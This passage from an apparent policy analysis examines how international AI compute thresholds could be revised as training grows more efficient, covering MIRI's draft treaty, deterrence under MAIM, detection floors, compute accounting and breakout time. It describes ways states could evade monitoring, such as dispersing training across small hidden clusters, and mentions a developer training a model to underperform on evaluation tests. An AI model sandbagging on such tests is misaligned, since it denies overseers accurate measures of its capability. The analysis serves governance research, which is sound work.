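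Governments could also change the effective limit by keeping the threshold the same and changing how operations are counted. The draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the technical body decided to count two 8-bit operations as one, developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic could do twice as much computation under the same threshold. Either government could veto such a change, but one might accept it in exchange for something else.

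Other countries would have very little say. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and take part in a review conference every three years. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two powers. Adding members would make the thresholds more legitimate, but if each new member got a veto, more changes would lapse. If each member independently had a 90% chance of approving a given reduction, the chance that all of them approved it would be 81% with two members, 59% with five, and 35% with ten.

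#### What happens by default

In the European Union, by contrast, a change to the threshold takes effect unless legislators object. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and names algorithmic improvements as one reason for doing so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. No single member state has a veto. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite this power as an example of how regulators could revise thresholds quickly.

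At r = 10, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.8 during a three-month wait and 3.2 during a six-month one. That is probably tolerable for a rule about paperwork. But having the power to change the threshold doesn't guarantee that the Commission will use it. The guidelines it published for developers in July 2025, almost a year after the Act entered into force, still used the original figure of 10^25 FLOP.

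MIRI's clause could work in the same way if an emergency reduction stayed in force until both governments voted to reverse it. The Director-General would then have a great deal of power, and each government would worry that the other might influence the appointment. The governments might accept this more easily if the Director-General could lower the threshold only so far in any one year, say to a tenth of its previous level.

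#### A number that stayed the same

Giving the decision to technical experts doesn't ensure that the number will reflect the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, the agency has used 8 kg since the 1970s.

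In the mid-1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency's figure of 8 kg of plutonium was far too high. They estimated that a country with advanced skills could make a one-kiloton bomb with about 1 kg, and a country with basic skills could make one with about 3 kg. They wanted the agency to cut its figure to 1 kg. The agency has kept it at 8 kg, although the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

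The comparison with a compute threshold is inexact, because the significant quantity guides inspections and doesn't prohibit anything. It also allows for material lost in manufacturing. Practical limits probably help explain why the figure has lasted. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, inspectors can't account for about 80 kg. That is ten significant quantities at the current 8 kg, or 80 if the figure were 1 kg. With a lower figure, the agency would have had to pay for much more inspection or admit that it couldn't meet its own goal. An AI treaty body would be under similar pressure to keep an outdated threshold if lowering it meant searching for much smaller clusters.

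### Letting test results decide

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to revise the threshold without first agreeing on r. They think a broad set of capability tests could keep it up to date. Regulators would adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed. They wouldn't use tests for dangerous capabilities to trigger a pause, because such tests can miss ways of failing that nobody has thought of.

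They don't give a formula, but the simplest version would lower the threshold in proportion to the fall in compute needed to reach a given test score. If the least compute used to reach that score had been 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a new model reached it with 10^24, regulators would divide the threshold by four. Nobody would have to forecast progress, because regulators would respond only after it had happened. Governments would still bargain over which tests to use and how to weigh them, but this might be easier, since it is less obvious in advance whom a particular test will favour.

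This approach is weak because developers control the evidence. A developer that wanted the threshold to stay high could keep its most efficient model secret, or train it to do badly on the chosen tests. Results would also come too late to stop the first more efficient model, because somebody has to train it before the threshold can fall.

Single records can be misleading too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the inefficient Grok 3 about a week after Grok 3's release. A strict version of the rule would then have cut the threshold sharply, although algorithms had hardly changed, and would not have raised it again, because the rule responds only to new records. Regulators could wait for a second developer to confirm each record, or use the median of several tests, but both would add delay.

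Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that their proposal needs more work and leave open which tests would be appropriate. They recommend a substantial safety margin until testing becomes more precise. They also suggest a regular panel of experts to revise the threshold. The panel might work well alongside the tests if its members could discard obviously misleading results.

### A threshold set by one state

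A state that relies on deterrence can announce a threshold, choose r from its own intelligence and change both whenever it likes, without anyone's permission. This is the quickest procedure but also the least legitimate. The rival has no say, and can't tell whether a lower threshold reflects better algorithms or a wish to hold it back. Publishing the evidence would help, but the most convincing evidence might be the deterring state's own efficient training methods, which the rival could then copy.

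American export controls on chips give some idea of how a rival might react if one state set the rate alone. On 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times). So acting alone doesn't avoid bargaining, because the other side can threaten to retaliate afterwards.

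The five procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Speed | Who has a say | What states bargain over | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the treaty | Continuous | Every party, once | The rate, before signing | The threshold keeps falling at the agreed rate |
| Yearly conference | Up to a year, or longer with ratification | Every party | Each new number | The old threshold stays |
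| MIRI's technical body | Immediate for urgent changes | The United States and China | Each change, and who leads the body | The old threshold returns after thirty days |
| Test results | As soon as a record is confirmed | Every party, when choosing the tests | The tests | The agreed tests still decide |
| One state alone | Immediate | That state | Retaliation and concessions | The rival complies or takes the risk |

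A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. The treaty could set a modest default rate, such as r = 3, and let the technical body lower the threshold faster when test results justified it. Slowing the fall would require both powers to agree. If r was really 10, the threshold would then fall behind efficiency gains by a factor of 3.3 for each year of deadlock, instead of a factor of 10. The main difficulty would be persuading either government to accept a threshold that keeps falling even when it objects.

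### What the United States and China have discussed

The American and Chinese governments are far from negotiating any of this. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they began a new dialogue, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese government announced the same arrangements but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

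Bessent said before the November summit that the dialogue would cover incident warnings, ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the meeting included this. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, but public reports don't make clear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

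None of these accounts mentions a compute threshold. The closest issue they cover is how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries could support.

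Public statements since then don't suggest much interest in limits on training. During his visit to Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. One of them, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Such a rule would limit behaviour, which officials can't check by counting operations before training begins. Gao was not speaking for the Chinese government, but his view is some evidence that its advisers prefer a different kind of rule.

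MIRI expects states to approach its draft treaty in stages. In its summary, the two countries first track their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits on training only after that. The incident channel would be a small part of the second stage.

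The discussions about testing may be more useful for a future threshold. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in China's Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If this led to common tests, the governments could use them to measure how quickly training was becoming more efficient. To do so, they would also have to tell each other how much compute each tested model had taken to train, which neither has offered to do.

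## Can deterrence work when the threshold changes every year?

If one state announced a falling threshold, whether its rivals would obey it depends on conditions that strategists first worked out for armies and nuclear weapons. Most of these conditions are harder to meet when the threshold keeps changing.

### What a threat needs

Drawing on research into deterrence, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for a threat to work:

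1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can see when the rival crosses it.
3. The threatening state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the threatening state is able to respond.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The response would cost the rival more than it could gain by crossing.
7. The rival's leaders pay attention to costs and benefits.

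The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step works only if he also believes he will not be shot if he stops. Otherwise he has no reason to stop. A state that announces a compute threshold therefore has to convince its rivals that it will not punish them for training below it.

According to Ford (2026), the strategist Keith Payne puts Schelling in a school of "easy deterrence", whose members thought states could meet the requirements for stable nuclear deterrence without much difficulty. Deterrence is harder with AI because AI development has no event comparable to a nuclear launch. A launch is unmistakable, visible in time to react and easy to trace to whoever ordered it, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

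A number in FLOP gives states something definite to discuss, which helps with the third condition. But algorithmic progress soon makes a fixed number fail the first condition. Lowering the number every year solves that problem but makes several of the other conditions harder to meet.

### A line with no natural place

Schelling noticed that states at war tend to keep to limits that stand out. They could agree to use no poison gas much more easily than to use a limited amount, because either side could ask why any given limit shouldn't be a little higher. No amount of training compute stands out in this way, and a threshold that falls daily doesn't even stay at a round number.

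A falling threshold makes it easier for a rival to advance in steps too small to justify a response, which strategists call salami slicing. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes a scenario in which the United States enlarges its data centres and training runs so gradually that China never finds a moment to intervene. If the threshold is falling, a state can get the same result by repeating a training run of the same size. Suppose the run is exactly at the threshold today and the threshold falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3). The same run would be 0.3% over the threshold tomorrow, 10% over in a month and three times the threshold in a year. It is hard to imagine a government choosing any particular day in that year to attack.

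Larger, less frequent steps would be easier to communicate. The threshold could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP on a known date, then stay there for about two years if r = 3. Between steps, however, it would be up to ten times too high or too low.

### Crossing the line by standing still

Suppose a medium-sized country builds a national cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents, worth a little over $60 million at 2025 prices. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, the cluster can perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one sixteenth of a 10^26 threshold. The country does one such run a year and never buys another chip. If the threshold falls threefold a year, the same run will exceed it after about two and a half years.

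The time until a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls to what a cluster can do in 90 days depends on its size and on r:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Largest 90-day run | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 30 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to start something, and compellence, which means persuading it to stop or undo something. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because the rival has to give way in public. A falling threshold starts as deterrence, but for this country it becomes compellence after 30 months, when the government has to give up training it has done openly from the beginning.

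The threshold applies to training runs, but satellites photograph buildings. For the first two and a half years, a rival that knows the size of the cluster can rule out a forbidden 90-day run without knowing what the chips are doing. After that, knowing the cluster's size is no longer enough to rule one out. The country could still comply by limiting its runs to 54 days after three years and six days after five, or by using the chips only to run existing models. But its rival would need inspectors or spies to tell a 54-day run from a 90-day one.

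Even the date of the crossing is uncertain. It comes after 2.8 years if the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, and after 2.3 years if they run at 50%. A rival that assumed 50% when the true figure was 30% could issue its ultimatum nearly six months too early.

#### Notice periods

Publishing a schedule years ahead would solve part of this problem, because a country buying chips would know how long it could use them for large training runs. Advance notice is a serious drawback only if efficiency improves faster than expected when the schedule was set. The threatening state would then want to lower the threshold further, but developers could keep training dangerous models until the notice period ended.

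The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities, but allows emergency cuts to the threshold without notice. Such cuts are workable when inspectors are on site and can stop a training run. A state that relied on sabotage instead would be threatening to attack others for breaking a rule they had only just learned about.

#### Exemptions

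The threatening state could instead exempt clusters that existed before a certain date. This would be fairer to the country with 2,000 chips, but old chips can still train a dangerous model. If the reference capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and r = 3, it will take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four years, and the exempt cluster could train a model with that capability in 18 days.

Exemptions also reward whoever builds first. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile compute before it arrives, and with an exemption date they would know exactly when to finish. Seventeen exempt clusters of 2,000 H100-equivalents could exceed even the original 10^26 FLOP threshold in 90 days, if states could connect them well enough to train a single model.

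A narrower exemption would let owners keep their chips but bar them from large training runs. Scher and colleagues propose roughly this. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, running existing models under inspection. The treaty's technical body could also permit training above the limit for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The threshold can still serve its purpose with these exemptions if inspectors can check how owners use the chips. Without inspectors, a secret project could pass as exempt work, because a rival can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a driving system or a general-purpose model.

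### Clusters that a rival can't find

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites ten times larger are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and developers often announce them. The 10,000 figure is a rough judgement, but it is a useful estimate of the detection floor, the smallest cluster a rival's intelligence services can reliably find.

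Today, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the detection floor of 10,000. If a rival's intelligence services find no site that large, they have some reason to believe that nobody is doing such a run. After about 13 months at r = 3, or six months at r = 10, the threshold falls below what a cluster at the detection floor can do in 90 days. Finding nothing is then much weaker evidence that nobody is crossing the threshold. A government willing to hide its cluster can probably cross it unnoticed, and the threat then applies mostly to governments that build in the open.

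Thirteen months may well be too optimistic. A developer could train for longer. If 10,000 H100-equivalents started today and the threshold fell threefold a year, their total compute would exceed it after about 25 weeks. Developers could also divide the work between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips might be able to train a model together. If slow connections between the sites didn't reduce their speed, seven clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents, each well below the detection floor, could exceed 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The floor is also likely to rise. Intelligence services look for big buildings and heavy electricity use, and as chips do more work per watt, an inconspicuous building can hold more H100-equivalents.

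Governments may also hide their clusters for defensive reasons. Writing for the think tank RAND, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's proposals include hiding and dispersing parts of the industry so that no rival could hope to destroy it in a first strike. This would probably work, but it would also make it much harder for a rival to check whether American developers were staying below any threshold. MIRI says in its research agenda that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly. It thinks they probably can at present, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips.

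#### Following the chips

One answer is to track chips from the factory onwards rather than look for buildings, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a state with good records might notice that 10,000 of them were missing even if it couldn't find them. MIRI would go further and move the red line itself to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. But smuggled chips may leave no records, as Barnett notes, and many chips were sold before anyone tried to track them. A state acting alone would also have only its own export records and whatever its allies shared.

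Monitoring gets harder even at known sites. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's owner shows what its chips have been doing and that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the owner has to account for all but 8% of that total. After three years at r = 3, it would be all but 0.3%.

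Compute can also be the wrong thing to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a rival may gain more from a new algorithm than from more hardware. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which seems to have surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Such a surprise would mean the threshold was already too high, even though nobody had crossed it and satellite images would have shown nothing unusual.

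### Breakout time

Arms control has dealt with a similar problem before. Under the 2015 agreement on its nuclear programme, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Only 5,060 of them, all of an old type, could enrich uranium. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the agreement. American officials estimated that breakout time would rise from two or three months to about a year, giving other states that long to notice and respond. In simplified form:

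breakout time = enrichment work needed / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

If a new centrifuge does five times as much work, a country needs only a fifth as many for the same breakout time. A limit on the number of machines alone would have failed once Iran installed better ones, so the agreement restricted newer types as well. The formula for training an AI model looks much the same:

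breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP per chip per year)

In the comparison with uranium enrichment, better chips are like better centrifuges, and a limit in H100-equivalents already allows for them. Better algorithms have no real counterpart in enrichment, because they reduce the FLOP needed to train a model of a given capability, whereas physics fixes the amount of work it takes to turn natural uranium into material for a bomb.

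If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the country with 2,000 H100-equivalents has a breakout time of four years. If training efficiency triples each year (r = 3), its breakout time falls to 16 months after one year and 54 days after three, even if it adds no chips. To keep every country's breakout time to at least one year, states would have to limit each country to about 8,000 uninspected H100-equivalents today, 2,700 in a year, 900 in two years and 300 in three.

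States could still borrow the idea of working backwards from the time they need to respond. If a government thinks it would take six months to confirm a violation, issue a warning and act, it can estimate how many chips a rival could have without being able to train a dangerous model in less time than that. This is more useful than choosing a FLOP figure without knowing whether it leaves enough time to react.

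Other parts of the Iranian case are harder to copy. Partly enriched uranium saves a country most of the work of making a bomb, much as an open-weight model saves a developer most of the pre-training. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could measure what was left. No government can remove a model that people all over the world have copied. Giving up centrifuges was also a relatively small sacrifice for Iran, which had little civilian need for them, whereas AI chips earn money for their owners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states dismantled their chips and chip factories, breakout might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips in use under inspection and accept a much shorter warning time.

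### Would anyone believe the threat?

States do sometimes attack a project before it succeeds. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even cyber sabotage could be very dangerous for China, because the United States has warned of a nuclear response to cyberattacks. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

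A falling threshold adds possible targets every year, and the new ones are less and less obviously worth a war. A threat against 100,000 chips that might soon produce superintelligence is fairly easy to believe, but the same threat against 2,000 chips that a friendly government has been running openly for years is not. If the threatening state tolerated those 2,000 chips, other states would reasonably conclude that it didn't intend to enforce the threshold.

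Efficiency gains also shorten the delay an attack can cause. MIRI expects sabotage to slow projects down rather than stop them, and notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Suppose an attack destroys two thirds of a project's chips and its researchers keep improving their methods. At r = 3, the remaining chips could train the same model in the same time a year later. At r = 10, the researchers would need less than six months to make up the loss.

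Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. The rival has to protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research, and protecting them reveals its intentions. This is a fair point, though it makes MAIM sound more like a way to make dangerous projects more expensive than a way to prevent them.

#### The promise not to attack

According to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a state that halts its own AI development loses about as much as one that suffers a successful attack. A fixed threshold weakens this objection to deterrence, because a state that complies can keep all its AI development below the limit. With a falling threshold, the state has to give up more each year. If a government announces in 2027 that it will tolerate training runs of 10^25 FLOP, it may be threatening to attack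 the same runs by 2030. The change might be justified, but the rival would have good reason to doubt the government's next promise.

Mazarr suggests an alternative to MAIM in which the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. A state that still wanted to make threats could borrow part of this idea by promising not to attack anything below the current threshold until the next date on the schedule. It would also need to obey the threshold itself. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to negotiate if China slowed down too.

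### A published schedule or a vague warning?

A published schedule makes such promises possible, but rivals can also use it to get around the limits. They can rush to finish their largest runs before each reduction, buy chips early, and stay just below the limit while improving their algorithms. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most law works well enough with vague standards such as "reasonable", while tax law, one of the few areas without them, is particularly fragile, and a schedule in FLOP would have much in common with tax law.

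The alternative is to leave the threshold vague. Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. A vague threshold would also let the threatening state respond to a new algorithm without first revising a schedule, and let it ignore a harmless run that was slightly too large.

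But NATO's borders are fairly stable, so Russia can learn roughly what its neighbours will tolerate, and what it learned last year is still useful. Rivals can't learn a vague compute threshold this way if it falls threefold every year. Suppose a government warns that it will respond to training runs of "around 10^26 FLOP" and a year later privately lowers its limit to 3.3 × 10^25. A rival that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would think it was at half the limit when it was about 50% over.

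Mistakes in the other direction are just as likely. AI Frontiers describes a case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and prepare to sabotage it, when China is actually building a national cloud computing service. If each government expects the other to make such a mistake, both have a reason to attack first. For these reasons, a published schedule seems the better choice if the threshold has to fall, even though rivals will exploit it.

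A state could set an exact threshold but stay vague about how it would respond if a rival crossed it. It might announce that it will demand an inspection after any run above the threshold, without saying what it will do if the rival refuses. Delaney argues that gradual escalation, starting with small acts of sabotage, can show a rival where the line is and leave time to negotiate.

MIRI sees a circular problem in using threats to obtain inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it may need the inspections to see them. It might therefore have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI projects, which the rival would probably resist as blackmail. Small acts of sabotage may also fail to communicate anything. *Refining MAIM* describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept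 developing AI at a slower pace.

Better communication can make deterrence only somewhat more likely to work. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The lack of clear red lines is one of his reasons for doubting that China would act. Even if a published schedule raised the chance of sabotage from 60% to 90%, the combined chance would be only about 38%.

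## When would the threshold reach universities, firms and small states, and what could be enforced then?

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would at first affect only the largest AI companies. If it falls every year, it will eventually forbid training runs that a university, an oil company or a small country could do on computers it already owns. Most of these owners have no interest in building superintelligence, and most proposals give them no say over the threshold.

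### How much computing do small owners have?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of the performance in its dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while that of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that the total performance of public clusters has still increased 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones.

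Epoch AI also lists individual clusters. MareNostrum 5, a national supercomputer in Barcelona, has 4,480 H100s, and TSUBAME4.0 at the Tokyo Institute of Technology has 960. Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company in Singapore, offers clusters of up to 1,024. Hut 8 has 1,000 and Iris Energy has 816; both companies started out mining bitcoin. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras has 2,016 of the older A100 chips, equivalent to about 640 H100s. NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, reports 300 H100s at Princeton University and 1,528 in Gefion, a Danish national system paid for by the state and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

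These numbers are probably incomplete and somewhat out of date. Epoch AI has retired the dataset, and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the performance of the world's clusters in March 2025. Some owners have presumably bought more chips since. But all of their clusters are tiny by industry standards. World capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so Princeton has about 1/50,000 of the total.

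### When the threshold reaches them

One H100-equivalent running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Multiplying this by the number of H100-equivalents in a cluster gives F, the largest training run the cluster can do in that time. The formula for a declining schedule then gives the time a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes to fall to F.

The table includes a consumer graphics card, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, for comparison. Its peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic used in training is about 210 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifth of an H100's.

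| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 90-day run (FLOP) | Years at r = 3 | Years at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,480 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gefion, Denmark | 1,528 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Sustainable Metal Cloud, Singapore | 1,024 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Hut 8, United States | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| TSUBAME4.0, Japan | 960 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
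| Iris Energy, Canada | 816 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Petrobras, Brazil | 640 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Illustrative university cluster | 500 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Princeton University | 300 | 9.2 × 10^23 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft | 16 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| One H100 | 1 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| One RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 10.9 | 5.2 |

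The largest named cluster is 15 times the size of the smallest, but the threshold reaches the smallest within two and a half years of reaching the largest at r = 3, and within 14 months at r = 10. Governments would have little time to learn from supervising the large national systems before they had to decide what to do about universities. The dates in the last few rows are much less certain, because r is unlikely to stay constant for a decade.

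A lower starting threshold would bring every date forward. If states started at 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, every named cluster except Princeton's could already exceed the limit in 90 days of training, and Princeton's would need a week longer.

The dates in the table show when an owner could break the limit by using every chip for 90 days, which universities rarely do because many researchers share their clusters. A group with a tenth of the chips could break it 2.1 years later at r = 3, or a year later at r = 10, so the limit would affect researchers later than the table suggests. But a rival state that couldn't see how the university divided its chips would have to worry from the earlier date.

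The row for 16 H100-equivalents may put the threshold's arrival slightly too late. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which is as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. If owners can reach that speed, the threshold reaches 16 chips ten months earlier than in the table at r = 3, and five months earlier at r = 10.

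#### Cheaper chips

The table also assumes that nobody buys better hardware. Suppose that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as it has recently, and that an owner keeps replacing its chips for the same amount of money. Its 90-day run then grows 1.39-fold a year while the threshold falls, so the time becomes:

t = ln(10^26 / F) / ln(1.39r)

For a university that has 500 H100-equivalents today, this shortens the time until the threshold reaches it from 3.8 to 2.9 years at r = 3, and from 1.8 to 1.6 years at r = 10. If its cluster grew 1.8-fold a year, like public clusters as a whole, the threshold would reach it after 2.5 years at r = 3 and 1.4 years at r = 10. But universities replace a cluster only every few years, so its capacity would grow in jumps.

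A limit of 16 H100-equivalents counts computing capacity, so falling prices don't change it, but they do let more people own a cluster that size. Individuals rarely own so many chips today. If prices keep halving every 2.1 years, capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $125,000 by late 2029, which many small businesses could afford.

### How falling requirements defeat a threshold

Lowering the threshold helps only on clusters that inspectors already watch, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). Elsewhere, it makes a dangerous run illegal but no harder to carry out. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year (r = 3), it would stand at 4.6 × 10^22 after seven years. The owner of 16 H100s could exceed that in 90 days without anyone knowing.

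Barnett's example of when control through compute would probably fail is a single consumer graphics card that can train a catastrophically dangerous model. On the table's assumptions, that is 10.9 years away at r = 3 and 5.2 years away at r = 10. If consumer cards also improve 1.39-fold a year, those figures fall to 8.4 and 4.5 years. This may never happen, though. A run of 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 2 billion parameters on 47 billion tokens, and the card's 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about that many parameters during ordinary training. Nobody knows whether a model that small could ever be catastrophically dangerous, however good the algorithm.

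Sixteen H100s seem a more realistic worry. In 90 days they could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and companies already sell useful models of about that size. Control could therefore fail years before a gaming PC was enough. Owners might also split one training run across many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as one reason states may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

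Barnett also warns that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell that a model is capable enough to set off dangerous development on its own. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to act early, starting with a register of existing chips. This is sensible if the register is cheap, but it doesn't settle how small a cluster is worth registering.

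### Export limits in the 1990s

The United States had to answer a similar question about ordinary computers. It required a licence to export high-performance computers to countries it distrusted, mainly because they might use them to design nuclear weapons and other arms. Officials set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed. In 1994 they raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From the following year, civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India had a limit of their own, and the government kept raising it:

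| Announced | Highest speed without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as one that the US government had classified as a weapon.

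The 1995 decision drew on *Building on the Basics*, a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. They argued that a useful limit has to lie between the performance of the most powerful computer that the government can't realistically control and the performance that the most important military applications need. If the first rises above the second, export limits no longer serve a purpose.

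Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged whether the government could control a machine by factors such as its price and size, how many the makers had sold and whether they sold through dealers. They also considered whether the owner could upgrade or maintain it without the maker's help, and whether foreign companies sold anything as good. In mid-1995 they thought machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and they expected this level to reach about 7,000 by 1997. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, later objected that the study offered too little evidence for these judgements.

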